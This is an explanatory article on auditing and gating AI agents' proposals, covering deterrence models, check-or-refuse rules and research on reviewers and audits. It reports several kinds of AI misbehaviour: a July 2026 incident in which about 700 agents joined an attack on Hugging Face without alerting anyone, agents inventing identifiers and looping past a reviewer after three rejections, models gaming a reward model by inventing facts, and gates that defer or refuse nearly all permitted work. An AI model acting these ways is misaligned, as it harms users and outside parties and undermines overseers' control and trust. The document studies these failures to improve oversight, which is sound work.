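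In the three-type simulation, if all 10,000 people claim the highest type, the authority must do 10,000 × (3 − 2)/4.5, or about 2,222, audits before people of the middle type stop gaining from the lie. A budget of 1,100 audits is enough if everyone is honest, since only 179 people then claim the highest type and 3,333 the middle one, and auditing them at the rates above takes about 1,032 audits. But if all 10,000 claim the highest type, the same budget covers only 11% of them. Someone who falsely claims the highest type then gets 3 − 0.11 × 4.5, or about 2.5, which is more than the 1 or 2 they would get by being honest, so no liar gains by becoming honest while the others keep lying. A budget that has worked for years could therefore fail suddenly if many proposers changed their behaviour together, as copies of the same AI model might.

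Above the threshold, the authority can prevent this by threatening to move its whole budget to auditing the highest claims whenever it receives too many of them. All these results assume that an audit of a false report always exposes it, and the paper leaves noisy or partial verification to future work.

Auditing some kinds of proposal less than others also gives proposers a reason to mislabel them. Hämäläinen and colleagues describe a tax authority that audits reported profits only up to a threshold, which is lower for a favoured activity such as research. A firm that does no research could label its spending as research and lower its reported profit to just above the research threshold. To prevent this, the authority has to verify either the profit or the label in every report that it would audit from an ordinary firm. Trusting the labels can be worse than ignoring them. A receiver that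 rarely audits proposals labelled "low risk" has the same problem, because the proposer chose the label.

### Proposers who differ in what they stand to lose

Real proposers differ in V and L. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give the example of an applicant who needs a higher score to get a loan. Earning a genuine credential would cost 0.6, while inflating a self-reported asset figure would cost 0.2. Being caught costs another 2, because the applicant loses the loan, worth 1, and pays a penalty of 1. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%.

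The applicant therefore gains from cheating what it saves by avoiding the honest route, which is 0.4 here. The lender could also reduce that gain by making the credential cheaper to earn. If the honest route costs more than the loan is worth to the applicant, it will not apply at all if audits deter it from cheating.

In an extension of the model, applicants differ in how much they lose when caught, while the lender audits everyone at the same rate. As that rate rises, applicants with the most to lose stop cheating first, followed by those with less to lose. The lender stops raising the rate when deterring the next group would cost more than it is worth. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that some remaining cheating does not mean the audits have failed.

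In the running example, suppose that 200 proposers would each make one unsafe proposal if they expected to gain from it, that V is 1 for all of them, and that their values of L are spread evenly between 1 and 9. An audit still costs four units, checks all four claims and always finds the false one, and each unsafe proposal would still do 200 units of harm.

| Share of proposals audited | Would-be offenders deterred | Cost of audits | Harm prevented by deterrence |
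|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 125 | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| 35.4% | 179 | 14,142 | 35,858 |
| 50% | 200 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The best audit rate is about 35.4% if we count only the harm that deterrence prevents. Raising the rate to 50% would deter the last 21 offenders, but it would cost another 5,858 units and prevent only 4,142 units of harm. The best rate could be higher or lower if we also count the unsafe proposals that audits catch.

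Ebrahimi and Franceschetti write that full deterrence with a uniform audit rate is optimal only in the limit of costless audits. Their theorem is weaker, since it also allows full deterrence to be optimal at the edge of the possible range. In the example above, auditing half the proposals and deterring everyone is the best policy once an audit costs two units or less. The stronger statement holds if proposers with very little to lose are rare enough, because raising the audit rate to deter the last few then achieves almost nothing. Whether it holds also depends on the size of the harm, since a receiver that faces a possible catastrophe may want to deter the last offender almost regardless of the audit cost.

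### Stakes and repeated audits

When a proposer keeps returning, the receiver can threaten its future income as well as the money it has now. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) analyzes how these threats combine in networks that pay strangers to provide services such as data storage or wireless coverage. Each provider deposits money, called a stake. If it fails an audit, it loses some or all of the stake and drops to a lower tier, where it earns less.

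Honest providers sometimes fail audits too, so what matters is how much more likely a cheat is to fail. Qazi calls the difference the detection gap. Cheating does not pay if:

stake lost + value of future income lost ≥ gain from cheating / detection gap

If cheating does not raise the chance of failing, the gap is zero and no penalty based on passing or failing can deter it. Auditing only a share p of the periods multiplies the gap by p and the right-hand side by 1/p. Halving the audit frequency therefore doubles the stake needed if the stake is the only deterrent. Providers must not know in advance which periods the network will audit.

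In one of Qazi's illustrations, the right-hand side is 20 with an audit in every period, but providers can afford a stake of no more than 10. The network makes up the rest by paying providers in good standing 10.5 more per period than those on probation. The difference has to be slightly more than 10 because providers value future income a little less than money today. If the network audited only half the periods, the right-hand side would be 40 and the pay difference would have to rise to about 31.6.

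Using larger stakes to make up for less frequent audits still burdens honest providers. If the network halves its audits and doubles the stake, an honest provider is wrongly penalised half as often but loses twice as much each time. Its expected loss stays the same, and it has twice as much money tied up. The threat of losing future income deters a provider only if it cannot simply come back under a new name, so rejoining must cost at least as much as a clean record is worth. Software agents may be especially hard to hold to one identity because programs are easy to copy.

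In such networks, a program collects the penalty automatically, which Qazi notes removes any doubt about whether a person would bother to punish an offender after the fact. It does not improve detection, however. The paper is theoretical, and Qazi acknowledges that two operating networks, Filecoin and Helium, have suffered substantial fraud. Filecoin already confiscates deposits from providers that fail storage checks. Qazi expects enforcement to be hardest in networks that sell computing, such as those that run AI models, because the output of a cheaper substitute can closely resemble that of the service promised. The stake needed to deter cheating may then be more than any provider can post.

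### When nobody sees an audit

An announced audit rate deters only proposers who believe it. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies a firm that cannot tell whether its inspector has the capacity to audit. In the paper's numerical example, an inspector with enough capacity audits 80% of the time if it makes its best effort and 20% if it does not, while one without capacity audits 2% of the time. An audit detects a violation 90% of the time. The firm gains V = 1 from an undetected violation and loses L = 4 from a detected one. If the firm ignores the future, it complies when it expects an audit rate of at least V/(V + L) divided by the detection rate, or 0.2/0.9 ≈ 22%.

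Suppose the firm thinks the inspector is equally likely to have capacity or lack it, and knows that an inspector with capacity would make its best effort. The firm expects an audit 41% of the time, so it complies. Then a period passes without an audit, which would happen 98% of the time with an incapable inspector but only 20% of the time with a capable one. The firm now thinks there is an 83% chance that the inspector is incapable. It expects an audit only 15% of the time, so violations have become profitable. After a second period without an audit, it expects one only 5% of the time, even though the inspector's real capacity has not changed.

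A firm that also cares about the future may wait longer before violating, because in Lukyanov's model a detected violation ends the relationship and with it the chance of later gains. Under the paper's assumptions, a long enough silence makes every firm that is willing to violate do so, even if the capable inspector is making its best effort. But the proof often requires a silence far too long to be of practical use. It requires 61 periods for a firm that values the next period half as much as the present one, and 9,892 for a firm that values it 99% as much. These firms are certain to violate after silences that long, but they could start much earlier.

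By contrast, an audit strengthens deterrence even when it finds nothing. If the firm had undergone such an audit in the first period, it would have put the chance of an incapable inspector at 2% and expected an audit 78% of the time from then on. A receiver that relies on deterrence therefore has good reason to tell proposers about every audit, including those that find nothing. A log that lists only violations doesn't show proposers how many clean audits the receiver performed.

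Deterrence also depends on how reliable inspectors are. Lukyanov compares inspection systems that have the same average audit rate but different gaps between the rates of good and bad inspectors. If the rates in the example were 12% and 70% instead of 2% and 80%, the firm would still expect a 41% audit rate at first. After one silent period it would expect 27%, which is enough to deter it. If the firm knew the audit rate for certain, it would learn nothing from silence. Similarly, proposers who can verify that the receiver audits a random 30% of proposals have no reason to change their estimate of the audit rate after a run of unaudited ones.

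### A field experiment on audits

People respond to announced audits, though less than the simplest model predicts. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but officials in randomly chosen villages learned in advance that theirs would certainly be audited. Olken measured missing money as the gap between what each village said it had spent and what engineers independently estimated the road should have cost. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points.

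The engineers measured missing money in villages with and without the promised audits, so the experiment could measure theft that the audits prevented, which a count of offenders caught would have missed. The announcement also worked as a commitment, since officials knew the audit rate before they spent the money. But it did not end the theft. An audit can miss theft, and detection may not lead to a punishment that outweighs the gain, so d and L can both remain low even when q is 100%. The experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so it does not show whether auditing 30% of the projects would have worked as well.

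## When to accept, check or refuse a proposal

In the running example, a receiver that audits 30% of the 10,000 proposals must decide on the other 7,000 without checking them. So far it has accepted them all, but it could use a stricter rule.

### Four rules for unchecked proposals

The 7,000 unaudited proposals include 140 unsafe ones and 6,860 safe ones. The receiver could accept them all or refuse them all. It could also accept only those that contain every typed claim it asks for, or only those whose reported values are well within the limits, such as a $50 refund when the limit is $200.

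Every proposal in the running example contains all four claims, so comparing these rules requires extra assumptions. Suppose half of the unsafe proposals and 10% of the safe ones are missing a claim. Suppose also that the reported values are well inside the limits in 20% of the unsafe proposals and 60% of the safe ones.

| Rule for unaudited proposals | Unsafe approvals | Safe proposals refused | Safe refusals per unsafe approval prevented |
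|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 140 | 0 | – |
| Accept if all typed claims are present | 70 | 686 | 9.8 |
| Accept if values lie well inside the limits | 28 | 2,744 | 24.5 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 6,860 | 49 |

Refusing every proposal rejects 49 safe ones for each unsafe one, because that is the ratio in which they occur. The two selective rules have lower ratios only because we assumed that unsafe proposals are more likely to omit claims and to report values near the limits. With other assumptions, either rule could have the lower ratio of the two.

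A dishonest proposer can get around both selective rules by filling in the missing field or reporting a smaller number. If the proposers of all 140 unsafe proposals did this, the receiver would approve every one of them and still refuse the same 686 or 2,744 safe proposals. Requiring typed claims therefore does little against dishonesty unless the receiver also audits some of them. With audits, a proposer with something to hide must either leave out the claim and be refused, or make a false statement that an audit could expose.

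A safety margin also protects against honest mistakes. If proposers misjudge a value by at most 5%, a receiver that accepts only values at least 10% below the limit will never approve a violation caused by such a mistake. However, the margin also excludes safe proposals that need to go closer to the limit. The receiver in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment requires unaudited proposals to come with typed claims unless the proposals are comfortably inside the limits.

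That receiver also refuses proposals when an audit is inconclusive, and an audit that checks no claims counts as inconclusive. If the receiver in the running example followed this rule with q = 0.3 and B = 0, it would refuse 3,000 proposals without checking anything. Unsafe approvals would fall from 200 to 140, but only because the receiver would approve fewer proposals. It would also refuse 2,940 safe proposals, and the unsafe-approval rate would still be 2%.

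### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the receiver will accept a proposal unless a check finds a problem. Let p be the chance that the proposal is unsafe, s the chance that the check recognises an unsafe proposal, H the harm from approving one and c the cost of the check. Accepting the proposal unchecked costs pH on average. Checking it first costs c, plus p(1 − s)H for the unsafe proposals that the check misses. If the check never rejects a safe proposal, it is worth buying when:

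p × s × H > c

In the running example, a full audit costs four units and never misses a harmful proposal. With p at 2%, it is worth doing once the harm exceeds 200 units, the level used in the earlier inspection game.

If all proposals look alike to the receiver, this calculation gives the same answer for each of them. Auditing a share q of N proposals saves a net qN(psH − c), so the receiver should audit either all of them or none. If H is 500, each audit costs four units and prevents ten units of harm on average. Auditing all 10,000 proposals then saves a net 60,000 units, compared with 18,000 for auditing 30% of them. If H is 100, each audit prevents an average of two units of harm, which is less than its cost of four, so the receiver should audit none.

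The receiver can check some of a proposal's claims rather than all or none. If two of an unsafe proposal's four claims are false, the first random check raises the chance of finding the problem by 50 percentage points, the second by 33 and the third by 17, while a fourth adds nothing. At one unit per check, the first is worth making once the harm exceeds 100 units, the second above 150 and the third above 300. If the harm is 200 units, the receiver should check two claims in every proposal.

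Auditing only some proposals therefore needs another justification, such as deterrence or a hard limit on resources. Deterrence alone accounted for the best audit rate of 35.4% in the earlier example with varied proposers. As an example of a resource limit, with H = 500 and a budget of only 12,000 units, the receiver can run 3,000 full audits and forgoes a further 42,000 units of savings.

Proposals may also differ in risk. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 proposals each have an 11% chance of being unsafe and the other 9,000 each have a 1% chance, which again gives 200 unsafe proposals on average. A full audit of a riskier proposal is worthwhile once the harm, H, exceeds about 36 units, while a full audit of a less risky one is worthwhile only when H exceeds 400. If H is 200, the receiver should audit all the riskier proposals and none of the others. It then audits 10% of the total and catches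 about 110 of the 200 unsafe proposals, compared with about 20 if it audited 1,000 proposals chosen at random.

If the receiver refuses proposals by default, the value of a check is that it lets safe ones through. *SafeCommit* (2026) tests a gate that lets an agent act on its stored memories only if the evidence supports the action. Without checks, the gate blocked action in 52.8% of episodes, and the agent completed 44.7% of its tasks. Allowing one well-chosen check cut blocked episodes to 2.4% and raised task success to 95.1%, with no material increase in unsafe actions. Raising the limit from two checks to four made no measurable difference. Each episode had only three to six possible states of the world, and checks gave deterministic yes-or-no answers, so one check may achieve much less elsewhere.

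### Why checks may not pay when the stakes are highest

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent should check a proposal more carefully as the possible harm grows, but only up to a point. In the paper's example, an agent stored a customer's address 60 days ago. If it is sending routine printed documents, confirming the address may be more trouble than an occasional mistake. If it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first, or decline to send the item if it cannot.

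Their model gives the agent three choices: act, check or decline. Applied to a receiver, each refusal costs κ, whether or not the proposal was safe, because the task remains undone. Approving an unsafe proposal costs H, and approving a safe one costs nothing. The receiver can buy one check that costs c and gives the right answer with probability r, for safe and unsafe proposals alike. If the proposal passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls from p to:

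p⁺ = p(1 − r) / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)]

Suppose a proposal has a 2% chance of being unsafe (p), a check is right 95% of the time, and the loss is four units for checking and 20 for refusing. After the check, the chance that the proposal is unsafe is about 0.11% if it passes and 28% if it fails. The table gives the average loss from each choice, assuming the receiver makes the best decision it can after seeing the result of a check.

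| Harm if unsafe | Accept unchecked | Check first | Refuse unchecked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5.5 | 20 | Accept |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6.4 | 20 | Check |
| 20,000 | 400 | 24 | 20 | Refuse |

With these numbers, the receiver should accept without checking if the harm is below about 282 units, check if it is between 282 and 14,640, and refuse without checking above that. At 20,000 units, even a proposal that has passed the check carries an expected harm of about 21 units, which is more than the loss from refusing it. The receiver would refuse whatever the result, so checking would lose four units without changing the decision.

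The middle range does not always exist. When the stakes are high enough that the receiver would otherwise refuse, checking pays only if:

c < π(κ − Hp⁺)

Here π is the chance that the proposal passes, which is 93.2% in the example. If the check cost more than about 17.6 units, it would not be worth running at any level of harm. With a perfect check, a proposal that passes is certainly safe, so the check is worthwhile however high the stakes are if it costs less than (1 − p)κ, or 19.6 units in the example. A receiver that faces extreme harm therefore gains more from improving the check's accuracy than from reducing its cost.

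The model allows only one check and assumes that p and κ stay the same as the stakes rise. In practice, refusing a valuable proposal may be a bigger loss than refusing a trivial one, which would raise the point at which the receiver should refuse outright. A second independent check would also raise that point.

Wang, Wang and colleagues built a gate called AMV-Guard that estimates whether another check could change its decision. They altered facts that the agent had stored, then tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents use tools such as messaging. Executing every proposed action would have caused harm in two thirds of the cases.

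A policy that checked everything it could within its budget still let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases, using an average of 1.98 units of that budget. AMV-Guard let none through and used 1.22 units. Both policies allowed every safe action. One likely reason for the difference in safety is how they decided whether to accept an action after checking. The check-everything policy went ahead unless some fact was unknown or impossible to check, whereas AMV-Guard also refused if too much risk remained.

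A gate that evaluates checks one at a time can refuse far too many safe actions. If an action depends on two uncertain facts, confirming either one alone may not be enough to justify going ahead, so neither check seems worthwhile. On the development data, AMV-Guard allowed only 17% of safe actions when limited to evaluating single checks, and 100% when it could consider pairs. It allowed no harmful actions in either case.

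The results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment where the researchers used only the core of the method. The gate let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 19.0% when the agent always went ahead, but it allowed only 70.5% of safe actions. Task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Checking everything let slightly fewer harmful actions through, at 6.3%, but reduced task success to 11.0%.

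### When the receiver runs out of evidence

A receiver with a fixed budget may have to decide before it has seen everything it needs. *Safe Under Budget?* (2026) studies this situation on simulated websites, using web agents that run on a small language model with 7 billion parameters. Some tasks required the agents to verify something before taking an action with side effects. When they had too few opportunities to verify, they sometimes completed the task without the required evidence. The problem was clearest with a partial budget, which let them act but not inspect all the evidence that mattered for safety.

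The same study tests a gate that blocks side effects until the agent has the required evidence. The gate reduced unsafe completions, but agents often declined to act when the budget was tight. It did not add budget for more checks, so it could only make agents refuse in some of the cases where checks were missing.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how many refusals a strict rule of this kind can produce. In the system it describes, three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system looks up past debates in which the models were about as confident and calculates how often their answer was right. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error and another for differences between the debates. The system acts on the answer if the result is high enough,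 and passes the question to a person if the result is still too low after the fourth round.

The user sets an error budget, the largest share of all questions on which the system may act and be wrong. The researchers reserve five percentage points of this budget for flaws in the estimate. With a 10% budget, the system therefore acts only when it is confident that an answer is at least 95% likely to be right. It deferred every question in all four datasets the researchers tested with this budget.

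This result was almost inevitable because the system compares each debate with at most 512 past ones, which leaves a margin for sampling error of about 7.7 points. Even if the models had been right in all 512, their estimated accuracy would have been only about 92%. The table shows how often the system acted with looser budgets.

| Dataset | Errors if the system always acts after round four | Acts with 15% budget | Acts with 20% budget | Acts with 30% budget |
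|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 0% | 74.4% | 97.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 74.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 29.8% | 48.8% | 64.1% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 0% | 0% | 22.2% |
| GPQA | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MuSR | 34% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On ARC-Challenge, acting on every answer would have produced about 5% errors, well within even the 10% error budget. The system still deferred every answer at 10% and 15% because it could not prove that the answers were reliable enough. More data would help. On MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, cutting the number of past debates from 5,319 to 1,329 reduced the share of questions the system acted on from 26.8% to 0.1%.

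The paper's main results use a different error budget for each dataset, ranging from 22% to 77%. All are higher than the error rate from always acting after round four, so a system that never deferred to a person would probably meet them too. The observed error rates are more informative. On ARC-Challenge, the system acted on 75.5% of questions and was wrong on 2.3% of all questions, compared with about 4.1% for methods that acted on everything. For each error it avoided, the system sent a person about 13 questions that the models would have answered correctly.

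A simple confidence threshold does about as well as Wang, Xie and colleagues' system. When they tuned the threshold to act on about the same share of questions, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the system's on all four datasets they compared. They say the advantage of their method is that it turns a stated error budget into a rule before deployment, without searching for a threshold on each task. That guarantee depends on assumptions that their tests can contradict but not prove. The benchmarks also measure wrong answers to exam-style questions, which may be easier or harder to recognise than unsafe proposals.

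### What happens after a refusal

A refusal is less of a setback if the proposer can come back with a safe version. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They ran 2,970 episodes with two openly available models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest setup, the agent acted without review. In the strictest, the same model also planned each step and checked the proposed action against the company's rules, and the agent could revise a rejected action.

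| Model and setting | Task success, no review | Task success, strictest review | Success without violations, no review | Success without violations, strictest review | Increase in text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
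| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

Review barely changed overall task success. The largest drop, 3.4 points for GLM-4-9B in the airline setting, is within the variation between runs. The "tax" in the paper's title was mostly computation, part of which went to the extra planning step. The benefit was also small, since almost every successful task with GPT-OSS-20B still involved a violation.

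This is surprising because the reviewer caught as many as 94% of the proposals that broke the rules. Part of the explanation is that in nearly 85% of interventions, the agents failed to find a safe alternative and either repeated themselves or stalled. But that does not explain why so many successful tasks contained violations. More than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop involved invented customer or order identifiers, and Sah and colleagues note that a reviewer that only reads text struggles to tell where an identifier came from. The 94% figure may therefore leave out violations that the reviewer could not recognise.

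The acceptance rule also had a loophole. If the reviewer rejected three attempts in a row, the system accepted the third so that the episode could continue. This happened in only 28 episodes, and ending those episodes instead would have removed one successful task. The loophole could matter much more with an agent that had learned about it, since the agent could get any action accepted by proposing it three times.

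The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of the verifier-tax finding as "Very Low" because nobody has independently replicated it. It also describes blocked agents as finding other routes to the same goal that bypass the check, but in the study they mostly got stuck. Both models in the study were small, and stronger ones might be better at finding safe alternatives or ways around the reviewer.

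To deal with invented identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose a stricter acceptance rule, under which a program would refuse any action containing an identifier that had not appeared in an earlier tool result. The program could check every proposal this way with little computation. The researchers have not yet tested how many safe actions the rule would refuse, for example when a customer types a valid order number that no tool has returned.

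## Whether trained AI agents respond to audits as predicted

The deterrence condition assumes that a proposer weighs the possible gain from an unsafe proposal against the expected loss. Village officials who hear that auditors are coming can make this comparison, at least roughly. An AI agent could come to act on this comparison in three ways. Someone could describe the audits and penalties in its prompt, the text it reads before acting. Its developers could train it with audits in place, so that penalties reduce the reward it learns from. Or a program could calculate the expected payoff of each option and show it to the agent.

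An agent that reads about the audit rate can change its behaviour as soon as the rate changes, but one that has only learned from fines may not know that audits exist. The fines made some behaviour less likely during training, and the agent keeps those habits afterwards whether or not anyone still audits it. Doubling the penalty after training would therefore not affect this agent until its developers trained it again.

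### Why training can lead to silence when reporting pays

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies teams whose members can stop unsafe work by reporting it. Each task has several witnesses, and a report from any one of them stops it. The team earns a shared reward for every completed task, safe or not, so stopping an unsafe task reduces every member's reward, including the reporter's. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. These audits are meant to deter silence, but they follow the same logic as audits meant to deter unsafe proposals.

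One reason to study silence is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had meant to give them. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the transcripts that outside investigators reviewed, no agent tried to alert a human. The agents worked on separate tasks and did not share a reward, so a team reward would have given them another incentive to stay silent.

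Suppose every task has k witnesses, and all the agents share one policy under which each independently stays silent with probability p. Let B be the total benefit of the tasks (elsewhere, B stands for audit depth). Let D be the agents' total expected loss, from fines and any other costs, if they all stayed silent.

A task goes ahead only if all k witnesses stay silent, which has probability p^k. Each agent pays for its own silence whatever the others do, so the expected cost is simply Dp. The team's expected reward is:

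J(p) = Bp^k − Dp

The reward is 0 if everyone reports (p = 0) and B − D if everyone stays silent (p = 1). When D is greater than B, reporting gives a higher reward than silence. It also gives a higher reward than any mixture of the two, because p^k is never greater than p. An agent that compared all its options would therefore report.

Training does not compare all the options. It repeatedly makes small changes to the policy in whichever direction raises the reward, so what matters is the slope at the current value of p:

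J′(p) = kBp^(k−1) − D

For a team that always stays silent, the slope is kB − D. If D is between B and kB, the slope is positive, so training pushes the team towards silence even though reporting would earn more.

The table shows the reward for B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4.

| Probability of silence, p | Expected reward, J(p) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.25 | −0.37 |
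| 0 | 0 |

If this team is completely silent and each of a task's four witnesses starts to report 1% of the time, the task has almost a 4% chance of being stopped. The team loses about 0.039 in benefits and saves only 0.015 in fines, so training reverses the change. As the team reports more, its reward keeps falling until the probability of silence, p, drops to (D/kB)^(1/(k−1)), which is the cube root of 0.375, or about 0.72. A team that starts below this point learns to report, while one that starts above it learns to stay silent.

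The first step away from silence is beneficial only if D exceeds kB, which is 4 in this example, or four times the level at which reporting becomes the best policy. With eight witnesses per task, it would be eight times that level. Additional witnesses give a team more chances to stop an unsafe task, but when they share a policy, they also make silence harder to unlearn.

Giving the witnesses separate policies can remove this obstacle at the same total deterrence of 1.5. Suppose one task has a benefit of 1 and the auditor concentrates on one of its four witnesses, which expects to lose 1.2 by staying silent. The other three expect to lose 0.1 each. The first witness can gain at most 1 from silence, so it learns to report whatever the others do. The task then never goes ahead, so the other three gain nothing from silence but still expect to lose 0.1, and they learn to report too. If the auditor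 instead spread the deterrence evenly, each witness would expect to lose 0.375 by staying silent. That is less than the 1 it gains from silence when the others are also silent, so a silent team would stay silent.

A second remedy is for all the agents to act on a single random draw, so that they either all report or all stay silent. A task then goes ahead with probability p instead of p^k, and the reward becomes (B − D)p. If D is greater than B, any increase in the probability of reporting raises the reward.

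The auditor could also change what triggers the fine. Take an example with one task, two witnesses who each stay silent with probability p, and a total expected fine of 1.5. If the auditor fines silence, the team's reward is p² − 1.5p, and a team that starts with p above 0.75 learns silence. If the auditor fines the witnesses only when the unsafe task goes ahead, the reward is p² − 1.5p² = −0.5p², which always rises as the witnesses become more likely to report. Casheekar and Tangirala show this only for the two-witness example and do not claim it holds for teams with many tasks.

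### What the simulated teams learned

These predictions assume that training follows the exact slope, but real training estimates it from samples. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore trained teams of 64 simulated agents with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents were very small neural networks rather than language models. Each team had 128 tasks, with either four or eight witnesses each, and repeatedly faced the same eight situations. All the tasks were unsafe in four of the situations and legitimate in the other four. Nobody told the agents which were which, so they had to learn from their rewards when to report.

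Every team started from a network that had already learned to stay silent. The researchers counted a run as successful if fewer than 1% of tasks went ahead in unsafe situations and at least 90% went ahead in legitimate ones.

In the trials, 51.2% of unsafe tasks went ahead when no two witnesses of the same task shared a network, compared with 84.8% when the researchers shuffled the agents among the networks and kept the audits the same. Separating the witnesses thus reduced unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21 to 45). But only nine of the 48 runs with separated witnesses met both targets, and eight of those nine were on teams where each task's witnesses were adjacent in a ring.

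Some of the advantage arose because the researchers had designed the audits for the separated witnesses. With audits designed for the shuffled groups, the difference fell to 26 points. When the researchers also doubled both budgets, it fell to about five points, a difference that could be due to chance.

A team of agents that shared a single network succeeded in none of 48 runs when the agents made independent decisions, but in all 48 when they used a common random draw under the same audits. The common draw also changed how the algorithm explored and how strongly it updated the network, so the shape of the reward may not explain the whole improvement. A practical drawback is that a team that can only act as one would have to stop all of its tasks or none of them, even if only one was unsafe.

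Larger audit budgets helped every arrangement in which the agents decided independently. The table shows how many runs out of 48 succeeded, with budgets given relative to the one in the main comparison.

| Audit budget | Witnesses in separate networks | Same, with audits spread evenly | Shuffled groups | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1× | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2× | 18 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
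| 4× | 29 | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| 8× | 44 | 41 | 45 | 35 |

At the original budget, the theory predicts that exact training would lead all the teams with separated witnesses to report in the unsafe situations, but most runs fell short. One likely reason is that the agents rarely tried reporting. At the start of training, a typical batch of 512 episodes had an 82% chance of containing no reports in unsafe situations, and so no evidence of what a report would earn. For a subset of these teams, training four times as long reduced the share of unsafe tasks that went ahead from 42% to 27%. The deterrence condition does not account for this difficulty because it assumes the proposer already knows what each option is worth.

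A second experiment compared ways to distribute the same number of audits. It used 24 new teams with eight runs each and kept the witnesses in separate networks throughout. On one of these teams, the budget allowed four audits among the 64 agents in each unsafe situation, a rate of about 6%. Every distribution produced the same total deterrence and made universal reporting the best policy.

The results still differed greatly. When the audits followed the theory of learning, 57% of unsafe tasks went ahead. When they were distributed to make silence as unprofitable as possible for any set of agents acting together, 99.6% went ahead. When they were spread evenly, nearly all did. A designer who had checked only whether reporting was the best policy would have expected all three distributions to work, but even the best succeeded in only 22 of 192 runs.

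Strong audits sometimes stopped legitimate tasks as well as unsafe ones. At four times the budget, teams that started from learned silence still completed 99.97% of legitimate tasks. The researchers then repeated the experiment after resetting the networks so that each agent initially reported 5% of the time. With audits that followed the theory, almost no unsafe tasks went ahead, but in all 96 runs with four witnesses per task, almost no legitimate tasks went ahead either. All 96 runs with eight witnesses met both targets.

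The auditor never fined agents for staying silent about legitimate tasks, so the collapse needs another explanation. Silence slightly lowered an agent's reward in every situation, and once the other witnesses of a legitimate task had reported it, staying silent lowered the reward without saving the task. The same network handled both safe and unsafe situations, so a habit of reporting could have spread from one to the other. The experiment did not separate these possible causes from the effects of the training algorithm.

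Auditing is easier in the game than it would usually be, because the auditor knows which situations are unsafe and can always establish that a witness stayed silent. However, a language model might recognise unsafe work from a description and report it without having learned to do so from fines. How far the results apply to teams of language models is therefore unknown.

### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

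In theory, a designer can make up for fewer audits by raising the penalty, since a 2% chance of losing 50 and a 20% chance of losing 5 give the same average loss. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this while training a language model.

Developers often train a language model on scores that a second model, called a reward model, gives its answers. The scores are imperfect, so the language model can learn to raise them without writing better answers. One of the paper's reward models gave higher scores to answers with confident details. Language models trained on its scores invented facts in at least 97% of their answers to questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that did not exist.

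In the audit experiment, the language model normally received its score from a small reward model. An audit replaced that score with the average from two larger reward models, which the researchers treated as the true quality. If the small model's score exceeded this average by more than a set tolerance, the audit also imposed a fine, equal to the excess beyond the tolerance times a multiplier. In the main comparison, the researchers chose the multipliers so that the audit rate times the multiplier was always 1.

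| Training condition | Answers audited | Fine multiple | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random audits, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random audits, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Every answer audited, no fines | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

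The win rate is how often two judge models preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this stage of training. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement. It measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests, so it cannot be converted into an unsafe-approval rate. The researchers used separate judges because the audits had fed the larger reward models' scores into the training, so those scores were no longer an independent measure.

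Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Across the three main conditions, the win rate rose by about four points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). Auditing at a 2% rate barely improved the answers, but the share of the gain in the low-compute score that the larger models' scores did not match fell from 41% to 20%.

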